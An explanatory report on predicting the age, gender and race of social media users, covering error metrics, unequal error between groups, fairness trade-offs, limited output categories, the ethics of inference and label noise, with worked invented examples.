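# Bias and fairness in predicting age, gender and race from social media data

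## How age, gender and race are predicted from social media, and what unequal error means

Demographic inference means predicting a person's age, gender, race or similar attribute from other data about them. On social media, these data are a name, a short biography, posts, contacts, photos and a record of activity. Few platforms publish their users' age, gender or race, so anyone who wants this information must ask the users or predict it. Prediction is inexpensive and works on millions of accounts at once, but it mislabels some groups of users far more often than others. These differences result from ordinary design choices about the categories, training labels, sample of users and inputs.

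Researchers mostly predict age, gender and race to learn who is in their sample. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age of Twitter Users* (O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter (now X) has a larger share of users under 30 and a smaller share over 65 than the US population, so the number of tweets about an illness is a poor estimate of the number of patients. In *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) applied a gender predictor to tweets about food poisoning from 33,208 US users. It classified 57% of the users in Los Angeles County as women, although the county has about as many men as women. A health department that treated those tweets as representative of residents would overcount women's complaints. The predictor was wrong for about one user in six, so the 57% is itself somewhat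 uncertain.

Marketers also predict these traits to sort customers into segments, and security analysts do so to profile the membership of online groups (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, 2017). Platforms predict age to keep children out of services meant for adults. Auditors predict race or gender to test whether an algorithm treats groups differently. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of language models that choose which posts to recommend, two models labelled each author's gender and minority status from their bio and posts. Mistakes in these predictions carry over into the audit's results, and *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that errors in predicted race can hide a real skew in who receives an advertisement.

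### From a profile to a category

Jing Miller is an invented user, a 41-year-old Asian American woman. Her bio reads "ICU nurse, mom of two, slow marathons", and her profile photo shows a running medal. She follows two running clubs and a nurses' union, and she posts mostly after night shifts.

A program first turns all this into features, which are numbers or yes/no facts that a statistical model can use. They might include the share of girls among American babies named Jing, the words in her posts, or the hours at which she is active. Some studies use surprisingly little information. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017), a review of 91 studies, describes one that predicted gender with 71% accuracy from five profile colours, and another that predicted race with 79% accuracy from the profile descriptions of a user's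 contacts.

The model learns its weights from other people's data. For the food-poisoning study, Cesare and colleagues trained and tested their models on 7,953 Twitter users. Crowd workers had judged each profile male or female, and the researchers treated those judgements as the true values, or reference labels. One method looked up the user's first name in US Social Security records. A second used short runs of letters and words in the name, and a third used the name's structure, such as the number of syllables and whether it ends in a vowel. A final model combined their outputs into a single score.

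Suppose a program gives Jing Miller a gender score of 0.55, where 1 means certainly a woman and 0 means certainly a man. A cut-off converts the score into a category, so the program returns "woman" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "man" if it is 0.6. The designer can also let the program return "unknown" for every score between 0.4 and 0.6. A race predictor that relies on surnames would probably classify Jing as White, because most Americans called Miller are White.

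A predictor can look more accurate when it is scored only on the users it labels. The Social Security look-up was right for 91.7% of the users it labelled, but it labelled only 68% of users. The combined predictor was right for 82.8% and labelled nearly everyone. If a missing answer counts as a miss, the look-up was right for only about 62% of all users.

Large language models can predict age, gender and race from a written instruction, without training for the specific task. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the profiles of 263 X users, adding one kind of input at a time. With only the username and display name, it got gender right for 94% of users, race for 69% and age, in six bands, for 35%. Adding the bio and three posts raised accuracy to 80% for race and 52% for age. Adding the profile photo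 raised it to 98% for gender, 85% for race and 58% for age, with all three correct for 49% of users. The team switched to GPT-4o for this last step, so the photo may not explain all of the improvement. They had also excluded every profile with ambiguous cues, which might well have ruled out Jing's.

In the early literature, gender was the easiest of the three to predict. Across the 91 studies in the 2017 review, accuracy for gender averaged 83% and sometimes passed 90%. Accuracy for age ranged from 43% to 95% and depended heavily on the number of age categories, with more categories giving lower accuracy. Accuracy for race averaged 82%, close to gender, but only 20 studies predicted race and eight of those reported no performance figure. O'Connor and colleagues reviewed 74 later studies of Twitter users and again found higher reported performance for gender than for age, but the metrics varied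 too much for a meaningful comparison between methods. The ranking is best read as a rough historical finding about averages, and it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for any one group.

### Measuring the errors

Early studies most often reported accuracy. The invented counts below show what that figure leaves out. In the example, a gender predictor has labelled 900 White and 100 Asian users, with equal numbers of women and men in each group.

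| Users | Women labelled "woman" | Women labelled "man" | Men labelled "man" | Men labelled "woman" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (900) | 410 | 40 | 430 | 20 | 93% |
| Asian (100) | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 60% |
| All (1,000) | 435 | 65 | 465 | 35 | 90% |

The standard metrics all come from the bottom row:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (435 + 465) / 1,000, or 90%.
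- Precision for "woman" is the share of users labelled "woman" who are women: 435 / (435 + 35), or 93%.
- Recall for "woman" is the share of women whom the predictor labels "woman": 435 / 500, or 87%. The remaining 13% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate for "woman" is the share of men whom the predictor labels "woman": 35 / 500, or 7%.
- Macro-F1 starts from the F1 score of each category, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and averages these scores equally. Here F1 is 0.897 for "woman" and 0.903 for "man", so macro-F1 is 0.90.
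- Mean absolute error is the average distance in years between predicted and true age. Suppose the two categories were age bands with midpoints of 25 and 45. Each of the 100 wrong labels would then miss by 20 years and the rest by none, which averages out at 2 years.

The predictor is wrong for 40% of Asian users and does no better than chance for Asian women, even though all of the figures above look respectable. In the age-band version, the mean absolute error is 1.3 years for White users and 8 years for Asian users. Because Asian users make up a tenth of the sample, their 40 errors lower overall accuracy by only four percentage points.

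Macro-F1 also guards against predictors that score well by favouring the largest category. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the race of survey respondents from the text of a single post and was right 79% of the time. But 79% of the respondents were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have been just as accurate. Recall was 96% for White authors, 22% for Hispanic authors, 17% for Black authors and at most 3% for Asian, mixed-race and other authors. The always-White program would have a macro-F1 of about 0.15. Macro-F1 does not help in the invented table, because the neglected group there is not one of the categories being predicted.

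### Two kinds of error gap

An error gap is a difference in error rate between two groups of users, and the table shows two kinds. In the bottom row, the gap is between the categories being predicted, as the predictor misgenders 13% of women and 7% of men. In the upper rows, the gap is between racial groups, which this predictor does not classify. It misgenders 7% of White users and 40% of Asian users.

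Real predictors have both gaps. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey by Lockhart and colleagues of 19,924 scholars who reported their own identities. Name-based tools got gender wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. For Chinese women, who are affected by both gaps, even the best tool was wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% in the invented table. The gap between women and men depends on the tool, though. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the usernames of 1,384 X users and compared the answers with what the users had reported about themselves. The model o3 identified men's gender clearly better than women's, while GPT-4o had no notable gap.

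Unequal error between predicted categories and unequal error between groups of users need different remedies. A designer can often shrink a gap between categories by moving the cut-off. If the program labels users "woman" at a score of 0.45 instead of 0.5, it misses fewer women and mislabels more men. Moving the cut-off does little for Asian users as a group if their names carry less information about gender in the data that trained the model. Reducing the error for them requires better inputs or better training data.

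Differences in error rates between categories also distort head counts. BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding) computes race probabilities from surname and place of residence. Pipal and colleagues report that when researchers use a cut-off to convert those probabilities into single labels, the method undercounts Black people by about 19% and overcounts White people by 16%.

### Why no single number settles fairness

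One simple way to define fairness is to require a single metric to be equal across groups. Three common candidates are equal accuracy, equal false positive rates and equal calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual proportion, so that among users with a score of 0.8 for "woman", 80% are women. For final labels rather than scores, the closest equivalent to equal calibration is equal precision.

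These demands collide when groups differ in their base rate, the share of the group that belongs to the category. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that one identity binds the quantities together for any classifier, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. With p for the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Recall determines how many women the predictor correctly identifies, and precision then determines how many men it mislabels as women. The false positive rate is the number of mislabeled men divided by the total number of men in the group, and that total depends on p.

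A predictor that identifies women with 80% precision and 80% recall in two online communities can still have different error rates in each. If each community has 1,000 users and the first is 50% women, the predictor correctly labels 400 women and mislabels 100 of the 500 men, a false positive rate of 20%. If the second is 30% women, it correctly labels 240 women and mislabels 60 of the 700 men, a rate of 8.6%. Accuracy also differs, at 80% and 88%. At this precision and recall, the different proportions of women make these differences unavoidable, even if nobody has treated either community carelessly.

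Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), during a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The result holds unless the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that, outside these two cases, no prediction can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

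Even when two groups have equal base rates, a predictor can make more errors on the group that is harder to predict. Suppose that half the White users and half the Asian users in a sample are women. A predictor estimates each user's probability of being a woman, giving every White user a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and every Asian user 0.6 or 0.4. Both sets of scores can be perfectly calibrated, yet with a cut-off of 0.5 the labels are wrong for 10% of White users and 40% of Asian users. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that, in general, calibration within a group makes the false positive and false negative rates, computed from the scores, rise and fall together. Better information lowers both rates. Without better information about Asian users, equalising the two groups' error rates requires making the predictions for White users worse.

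The conflict between calibration and equal error rates can be partly avoided. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the categories produced by the cut-off, so no single output has to satisfy both. Using a separate cut-off for each group can also equalize error rates, but it requires knowing each user's group, which is often unknown in demographic inference.

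So the choice of criterion has to depend on how the predictions are used. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, and the two communities above show why those rates can differ without a fault in the predictor. For an age check that sends suspected minors to a second, stricter test, equal false negative rates may matter most, because a child whom the first test misses never reaches the second. An advertiser who pays for each woman reached cares about precision.

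A researcher estimating the share of women in a sample needs errors that cancel, with as many women labelled as men as men labelled as women. In the invented table, the predictor labels 65 women as men but only 35 men as women, so it counts 470 women when there are 500. If the two numbers were equal, the estimate would be exact however many users were mislabelled, though those users' labels would still be wrong.

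## The categories a predictor can return

A predictor cannot classify a user correctly if the correct answer is missing from its list of possible outputs. The designer chooses that list before training begins, so better inputs, more training data or a different cut-off cannot correct these errors, though each can reduce the errors described so far.

### Two genders

A predictor that can return only "woman" or "man" is wrong for every nonbinary user it labels. If 20 of the 1,000 users it labels are nonbinary, its accuracy cannot exceed 98%. Published accuracy scores rarely reflect this limit, because testers usually sort the test users into the same two categories. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on recognising gender from images and found that 94.8% treated gender as binary. Pipal and colleagues note that, in the survey of scholars described earlier, every tool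 misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) presents M3, a model that predicts the age and gender of Twitter users from their names, bio and profile photo. The researchers trained it on users who had declared themselves women or men, and they acknowledge that it does not support nonbinary identities. M3 returns gender as a score on a continuous scale. A middling score, such as Jing Miller's 0.55, means that the evidence is weak or mixed, not that the user belongs to a third category. A nonbinary user called Emily could easily score 0.95.

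Adding an "unknown" option still leaves nonbinary people without a correct label. Google's *About demographic targeting* lists three options for advertisers: "Female", "Male" and "Unknown", the last for people whose gender Google has not identified. Google therefore either mislabels nonbinary people or groups them with people it has too little data about. Twitter also inferred only two genders, and *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot survey in which nearly 20% of those inferences were wrong.

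### Four or five races

Pipal and colleagues compared name-based race predictors on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The main comparison allowed only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian as answers. None of these could be right for the 2,000 voters who had reported something else (about 1,200 "Other", 520 American Indian and 280 more than one race), so the team left them out of the main accuracy figures. The best tool was right for 78.5% of the remaining voters, or 70.6% of all voters if the excluded ones count as errors. The team chose the size of each group, so this drop applies to the sample and not to the state's electorate.

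Some of the language models in the comparison answered "Middle Eastern" for certain names, and the scoring treated that answer as no label. The US government's standard also had no such category until 2024. It classed people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White, so a tool built on older census data does too. One Twitter study that Keyes quotes used face-analysis software that returned only Asian, Black or White, so it had no correct label for many Latino users.

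Designers can add an "Other" category, as Yang and colleagues did, so that every user fits somewhere. But a Navajo user and a Lebanese American user then share a label, and nobody can compute an error rate for either group. Designers can also split categories, which leaves fewer training examples for each one. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026) divided "Asian" into East, South and Southeast Asian when they labelled 5,670 computer science professors.

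Longer lists of races still fail multiracial users if the predictor must choose one entry. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling* (Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues, 2020), a study of the #MeToo movement, assigned each user at most one race or ethnicity and lists this as a limitation. Returning a probability for each race doesn't solve the problem if the probabilities must add up to 1, because 0.5 for Black and 0.5 for White could mean either that the user is both or that the prediction is uncertain. A predictor that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each race can distinguish these cases if its training labels allow more than one race per person.

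### Age bands

Most predictors sort users into age bands, which discards the distance between ages. M3 has four bands: 18 and under, 19–29, 30–39, and 40 and over. Google's advertising scheme has six, all for adults: 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, and 65 and over. Suppose a program predicts the ages in years of five invented users, the last of whom is Jing Miller, and a researcher then scores the predictions with each set of bands.

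| True age | Predicted age | Years off | M3's bands | Google's bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 30 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 34 | 35 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 25 | 34 | 9 | wrong | right |
| 30 | 39 | 9 | right | wrong |
| 41 | 79 | 38 | right | wrong |

The mean absolute error is 11.6 years whichever bands the researcher uses, but accuracy is 60% with M3's bands and 40% with Google's. Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction falls in the right band, so a one-year mistake can count as an error and a nine-year mistake as a success. *What's my age?* (2018) points out that a recommendation system with a 17–30 band will treat an 18-year-old and a 28-year-old alike. M3's youngest band includes 18-year-olds, so M3 cannot separate minors from adults where adulthood starts at 18.

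Wang and colleagues used coarse age bands to match census tables and because people struggle to place a profile in a narrow band. Their crowd workers chose among seven bands, and the team merged the four covering people aged 40 and over before measuring how often the workers agreed. Even so, agreement averaged only 0.57 for age, compared with 0.81 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. M3's macro-F1 on the same profiles was 0.43 for age and 0.92 for gender.

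Merging everyone over 40 makes those scores look better than they would with narrower age bands, because confusing a 45-year-old with a 75-year-old no longer counts as an error. It also limits M3's usefulness for reweighting Twitter samples to match the census, which Wang and colleagues designed it to help researchers do. Suppose half of a country's over-40s are 60 or older, but only a tenth of the over-40s on the platform are. If 20% of people aged 40 to 59 have some illness and 60% of older people do, the true rate among over-40s is 40%, but the rate among those on the platform is 24%. Giving all over-40s on the platform more weight leaves the 24% unchanged. The researcher would need to give more weight to users aged 60 or older, and M3 doesn't distinguish them from other over-40s.

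This loss is partly a choice. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) used ten bands, from under 12 to over 65, and found accounts whose followers were disproportionately old, such as that of a retired rugby player. Yet most of the age studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed capped predicted age between 30 and 40, perhaps because social media users tend to be young. Cesare and colleagues consider a prediction in years harder but more useful, since anyone can later sort it into whatever bands they need. *ReportAGE* (2021) also argues for exact ages, which cannot be recovered from bands, because every study draws its bands differently.

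### Identity, perception and records

Even a complete list of categories doesn't settle which fact the label should match. A self-identified attribute is what users say about themselves. A perceived attribute is what other people assume from a name, a face or a voice. A recorded attribute is what an official file contains, such as the sex on a birth certificate or a date of birth. These can coincide, as when a voter file stores the race that voters report, but they can also conflict. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a woman named Alex, whom strangers might take for a man on paper and a woman in person.

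Names, texts and photos carry different parts of this information. A name links a user to the records of other people with that name and suggests how strangers will interpret it, but it cannot show how the user identifies. A text can contain a direct statement, such as a pronoun, an age or Jing's "mom of two". Without one, a predictor can rely only on writing habits that were more common in one group of its training users. A photo of a face shows apparent age and the features strangers use to guess gender and race, but Jing's photo is of a running medal and shows none of these.

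The gender and race that others perceive often match how people identify, though less reliably on social media than in settings with cleaner data. Barnes and colleagues labelled professors using name-based tools and students' judgements of public photos, then surveyed the professors to check the labels. The labels matched 92% of answers about race and 98% of those about gender. But 75% of the respondents were men and 84% belonged to majority racial groups, so these averages could hide much lower agreement for everyone else. An and Weber's rougher check on Twitter in 2016, which Keyes describes, compared the results of face-analysis software with gendered words in users' bios. The software agreed for 82% of users who described themselves with words like "mom" or "girl" and 86% of those who used words like "dad" or "guy".

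Dong and Wang argue that the purpose should determine which attribute to measure. A recruiter screening résumés reacts to the gender a name suggests, and an interviewer reacts to the gender an applicant appears to have. A study of either therefore needs perceived gender rather than the applicants' own identities. Public health statistics on race, by contrast, require self-identified race.

### Whether to infer at all

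Keyes argues that designers should not build or deploy software that recognises gender from images, because gender is something people know about themselves and the software assigns it from outside. Adding trans people to the training data or categories to the output would not fix this, since even a correct label would rest on someone else's judgement. The software also misclassifies trans people more often than others, and many of them already face misgendering every day. Researchers who use a two-category tool cannot study nonbinary people.

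Keyes's alternative is to ask users, or to rely on what they disclose in their profiles, including pronouns and informal terms such as "enby" for nonbinary. The objection is therefore to assigning gender, and most of it doesn't apply to a program that only collects users' own statements. Keyes also suggests that advertisers target the interest they care about instead of using gender as a stand-in. Google's help page describes a gardener, Sarah, whose browser could be added to the "female" category because most readers of the gardening sites she visits are women. A company that sells garden tools could target her interest in gardening without inferring her gender.

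Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, asked 13 trans people, three of them technologists, what they thought of such software. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people it would classify. Seven thought misgendering by a machine would be worse than misgendering by a person, some because computers seem objective. Three expected it to feel the same, and three thought it would be easier to dismiss. The participants responded to imagined scenarios, and 13 people cannot represent all trans users. Hamidi and colleagues recommend that systems tell users about any gender classification, let them opt out and let them define their own gender, but unlike Keyes, they do not call for an end to gender recognition.

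The best argument for inference is that unequal treatment can otherwise go unmeasured. US lenders are often not allowed to record an applicant's race, and in 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used BISG to detect racial disparities in car loans. Starting from 256,650 users, Mueller and colleagues inferred the gender and race of #MeToo participants and found that white women's tweets were overrepresented. Critics had already accused the movement of sidelining women of colour, and the estimates made it possible to test that criticism at scale. Barnes and colleagues used their labels to show that women and minoritised racial groups tend to be less central in scientific co-authorship networks.

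Asking users instead, as Keyes proposes, may leave out many people. Only 15% of the professors whom Barnes and colleagues surveyed replied, and people who disclose their gender or race may differ from those who don't. Users' answers also cannot establish how others perceive them, which matters when studying discrimination by recruiters or strangers online. A complete ban on prediction would remove some measurements that self-disclosure cannot replace.

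But the case for using predictions to measure discrimination covers only groups the predictor can return. Dong and Wang, who defend some uses of inference, concede that it is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against trans and nonbinary people. They also accept Keyes's moral objection and call every gender prediction illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, though they think a measurement built on such predictions can still be valid. They would allow gender prediction only where it brings a benefit against discrimination that no other reasonable method can achieve. Ad targeting like that in Google's gardening example would fail this test.

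Dong and Wang limit their argument to gender, though they think much of it may apply to other attributes. The argument carries over fairly well to race, where people also hold identities that outsiders misread. It is weaker for age, since a date of birth does not depend on how a person identifies. Predicting age without consent still raises a privacy objection.

One compromise is to publish estimates for groups and never label individuals. Dong and Wang recommend this because a total makes no firm claim about any one person. But the program must still score every user to produce the total, and someone could reuse those scores. BISG, for example, began as a tool for studying disparities in health care, and Dong and Wang note that advertisers can use it to target individuals. Totals also leave out any category the predictor can't return. If each user's probabilities of being a woman and a man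 add up to 1, the estimated number of nonbinary users is always zero.

Adding up probabilities can also give inaccurate results. Dong and Wang prefer raw probabilities to single labels because probabilities can reduce statistical bias. Among the North Carolina voters, though, Pipal and colleagues found that weighting by probability understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 58% to 81%, while single labels understated it by 36% to 65%. If a method gives a Black Democrat a 40% probability of being White, 40% of that person's registration counts towards the White total, and the groups look more alike than they are. A method that estimated race and registration jointly came within 0.012 of the true gap of 0.529, but it assumes that a voter's name adds no information about registration once race and location are known. Anyone who takes the middle course should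 therefore check the group estimate against self-reports where some exist, and delete the individual scores afterwards.

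## Errors in the labels used for training and testing

Wrong labels can teach a predictor mistakes during training and distort its measured error rate during testing. Asking users directly would usually give the best labels, but few researchers can do so. Most instead use ages entered at sign-up, birthday posts, phrases in bios, other people's guesses, face-analysis software, or surveys and voter files linked to accounts. Each of these sources contains errors, called label noise, that affect some groups more than others. O'Connor and colleagues found no standard labelled dataset for predicting the age or gender of Twitter users, so one published predictor may score higher than another only because its labels were easier to predict.

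### Ages entered at sign-up

A platform that wants to train an age predictor already has a label for nearly every account, because new users normally enter a date of birth. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that most well-known services did nothing at sign-up to check children's ages beyond asking them. Most of the resulting errors are children recorded as older than they are, because a child who enters a true age may be refused an account or denied direct messaging, while an adult gains little by claiming to be 13.

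A false age also persists. If an 11-year-old enters a date of birth that makes her 13, the usual minimum age, the platform will record her as 16 when she is 14 and as an adult when she is 16.

*Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024), a survey of 1,709 social media users aged 8 to 17 by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimates how many children have a profile that overstates their age. Among children aged 8 to 15 with their own profile, 36% had a recorded age of at least 16. Among those aged 8 to 17 with a profile, 22% had a recorded age of 18 or over. The share recorded as 18 or over was 17% at ages 8 to 12, 26% at 13 to 15 and 28% at 16 and 17.

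These estimates are rough. A fifth of the children did not know what age they had entered, so Ofcom estimated their age at joining from how long they had used the platform. If the estimate was under 13, Ofcom assumed that they had entered 13. If a child had different ages on several platforms, Ofcom counted the oldest, so the 22% figure is higher than the share recorded as adults on any single platform, which ranged from 10% on Pinterest to 21% on Facebook and X. But some children may not have admitted to using a platform underage, and Ofcom treats its figures as minimums.

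Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on a survey of about 1,000 parents and children three months later. The workaround children reported most often was listing their age as 16 or above (37.1%). According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms initially missed some under-16 accounts because their declared age was over 16. A predictor trained on those declared ages would have learned from false labels.

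Sign-up ages also leave out the youngest users. On a platform with a minimum age of 13, no new account can have a recorded age of 11, so the predictor has no correctly labelled 11-year-olds to learn from. Yet 40% of under-13s had a profile on a social media app, according to Ofcom research summarised in MLex's *70 percent of UK children under 13 use online platforms* (2025).

### Birthday posts and phrases in bios

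Users sometimes state their age in a post, and a program can search for these statements. "Happy 21st birthday to me" gives both an age and a date, so the program can work out the user's age at any later time. But if Jing Miller posts "happy 12th birthday to my boy", a search that doesn't check whose birthday it is will label her as 12. Parents are especially likely to be mislabeled this way, as are fans who congratulate a celebrity. Someone who jokes about turning 29 for the fifth time also gets the wrong label.

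Most users get no label from such searches, including those who keep their birthday private. People may also be more likely to state their age at 18, 21 or 30 than at 43, which would leave some ages with few examples. Users rarely state their age in their bios either. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) looked for phrases such as "21 yr old" and "born in 1989" and found them for only 0.2% of the Twitter users in their dataset.

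Statements of race are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, began with 2.67 million users whose bios contained one of ten English keywords, including "black", "white", "asian" and "latina". Many of these bios did not describe the user's race. The team scored each bio by how close the keyword was to words people use to describe themselves, so that "Black farmer" scored higher than "Black beans farmer". Of the high-scoring bios they checked by hand, 76.7% contained a real self-report.

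Four filters then removed other colour words, keywords followed by a plural ("white people"), stock phrases such as "black sheep", and keywords inside quotation marks. The filters raised the share of real self-reports to 86.8%, so about one label in eight still came from a bio that did not state the user's race.

The errors probably fall mostly under "Black" and "White", since those words are also colours. Hispanic and Asian users are more likely to be missing. A stricter search accepted only a racial keyword followed by a word for a person, as in "Black woman" or "Asian guy". Of the 112,000 users it labelled whose accounts were still available in 2019, only 1.4% were Hispanic. The researchers also left out Native Americans, people of two or more races and anyone who named a country of origin, such as "Colombian" or "Chinese-American". The bios date from 2011 to 2019, so the exact proportions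 may have changed.

### Guesses by people and software

Annotators can label users who never state their age, gender or race. In 2013, thousands of visitors to a Dutch website played a game in which they guessed the sex and age of Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) analysed 41,989 guesses about 200 users. They took the true values from other annotators who had also seen the users' profiles and any Facebook or LinkedIn pages.

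For 84% of users, most players guessed the user's sex correctly. They took 16 men for women and 16 women for men, so the error rates for the two sexes were almost equal. The users they misjudged wrote in ways that did not fit the players' expectations. After reading tweets with hearts in them, 77% of players took a 16-year-old boy for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. Only 46% correctly guessed that a 40-year-old who joked about the Dutch cabinet was a woman.

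The players' average guess of a user's age was off by 4.8 years. Players overestimated the ages of the youngest users and underestimated those of users from their late twenties onwards, by more as age increased. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people of working age write more formally because their jobs require it, which leaves fewer clues to their age. A dataset labelled this way would record many older users as younger than they are, and so would have too few users labelled as older.

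Annotators are more accurate when they have more information, such as the public photos and real names of the professors in the study by Barnes and colleagues. But many social media profiles have neither a clear photo nor a full name.

Some researchers have used face-analysis software instead of annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to know which groups make topics trend on Twitter, so they ran users' profile photos through Face++, a commercial service. They kept only users whose photos had exactly one recognisable face, which reduced the sample from about 4 million US users to 1.7 million. Jing Miller, whose photo shows a medal, would have had no label.

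To check Face++, Chakraborty and colleagues had three volunteers label 100 of the photos. The volunteers' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was 1.0 for gender, 0.865 for race and 0.58 for age group. Face++ matched their majority label for 88% of photos on gender, 79% on race and 68% on age group. Its own confidence scores averaged 95% for gender and 86% for race, about seven points too high if the majority labels were right.

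The volunteers agreed perfectly on gender, but they could still have been wrong, since three people who look at the same photo of a trans woman could all misgender her. The check was also too small to compare groups. Face++ classified about 14% of the full sample as Black, so 100 random photos would include only about 14 Black users.

Face++ had no Hispanic category, so it labelled every Hispanic user White, Black or Asian. It classified 18.3% of the study's users as Asian, while only 4.8% of the US population is Asian. Some of that difference may be real, but mislabelling could explain most of it. If the true share were 5% and Face++ labelled 14% of everyone else as Asian, the total would be about 18%. The software disagreed with the volunteers about race on 21% of photos, so errors on that scale are possible. These figures describe software from 2016 and are weak evidence of how well current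 systems perform.

### Surveys and voter files

A survey can ask people for their age, gender and race along with their username. Wood-Doughty and colleagues consider these answers the best available labels, but note that surveys are expensive and produce small or skewed datasets. The survey dataset they used for testing had 3,572 Twitter users, of whom 81% were White and about 130 were Asian.

Voter files are much larger, and in some US states they include the race that voters reported. The North Carolina voters in the study by Pipal and colleagues came from such a file. To label social media accounts from a voter file, a researcher has to match each account to a voter by name and location. This leaves out people who post under a pseudonym, non-citizens and nearly all minors. Matching can also fail for a woman who changed her surname when she married but is registered to vote under her old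 one.

A wrong match labels the user with the race of someone who has the same or a similar name. That person will often belong to the group in which the name is most common, which is also the group that a name-based predictor would predict. The label and the prediction can then be wrong in the same way.

### What wrong labels do to a test

The effect is easiest to calculate when there are two categories and the label errors are independent of the predictor's errors. Let *e* be the predictor's true error rate and *r* the share of labels that are wrong. The test records an error whenever the prediction and the label disagree, which happens if exactly one of them is wrong. The measured error is therefore

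e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = e + r(1 − 2e)

Suppose a predictor is wrong for 5% of users in each of two groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in group A and 15% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct predictions with a wrong label | 38 | 285 |
| Wrong predictions with a correct label | 98 | 85 |
| Total recorded as errors | 136 | 370 |
| Measured error | 6.8% | 18.5% |
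| True error | 5% | 5% |

The test shows a gap of almost 12 percentage points that does not exist. An auditor who trusted this result might spend money improving the predictor for group B when errors in the labels caused the apparent gap.

Independent noise can also hide a real gap. The formula gives the same result if *e* and *r* are swapped, so a group with 15% true error and 5% label noise also has a measured error of 18.5%. Its predictions would look as accurate as group B's, although the predictor is wrong three times as often for its members. Even when both groups have the same noise rate, the measured gap is only 1 − 2*r* times the true gap, so 15% noise shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 14.

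If the label and the prediction are both wrong about a user, they agree, so the test counts the prediction as correct. In general, the measured error is *e* + *r* − 2*b*, where *b* is the share of users for whom both are wrong.

In the invented table at the start of this report, a gender predictor was wrong for 40 of 100 Asian users and about 7% of White users. Suppose annotators guess gender from the same names and make the same mistake as the predictor for 35 of those 40 people, but label everyone else correctly. The measured error for Asian users then falls to 5%, so the 33-point gap disappears and the predictor seems slightly better for Asian users than for White users.

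Nguyen and colleagues also trained a program to guess users' sex from the tweets shown in the Dutch game. The program was wrong for 31% of the 200 users, and the players' majority guess was wrong for 16%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about roughly 10 users, and their guesses would have differed for 37%. In fact, both were wrong about 21 users, and their guesses differed for only 26%. A researcher who used the players' majority guesses as labels would therefore have reported an error rate of 26% instead of 31%. The program and the players had probably learned the same stereotypes about how women and men write.

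False sign-up ages can make a platform's own tests of an age predictor misleading. If many 14-year-olds have a recorded age of 17, a predictor that learns to return 17 for their accounts scores well, while one that correctly returns 14 appears to be three years off.

### What wrong labels do to training

Random label errors do less damage in training than in testing. Suppose 15% of gender labels are wrong, equally often for women and men, and that 95% of users with a certain kind of profile are women. About 81.5% of these users will have the label "woman" in the training data, because some women are labelled "man" and a few men are labelled "woman". A model with enough data will give these users a score of about 0.815 instead of 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will still classify them as women.

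But the scores have moved towards the middle, which matters if the predictor can abstain. With the same noise, a score that should have been 0.64 becomes 0.598. If the predictor returns "unknown" for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, this user now gets no label. A group with noisier training labels can therefore have lower coverage, even if its members are no harder to classify.

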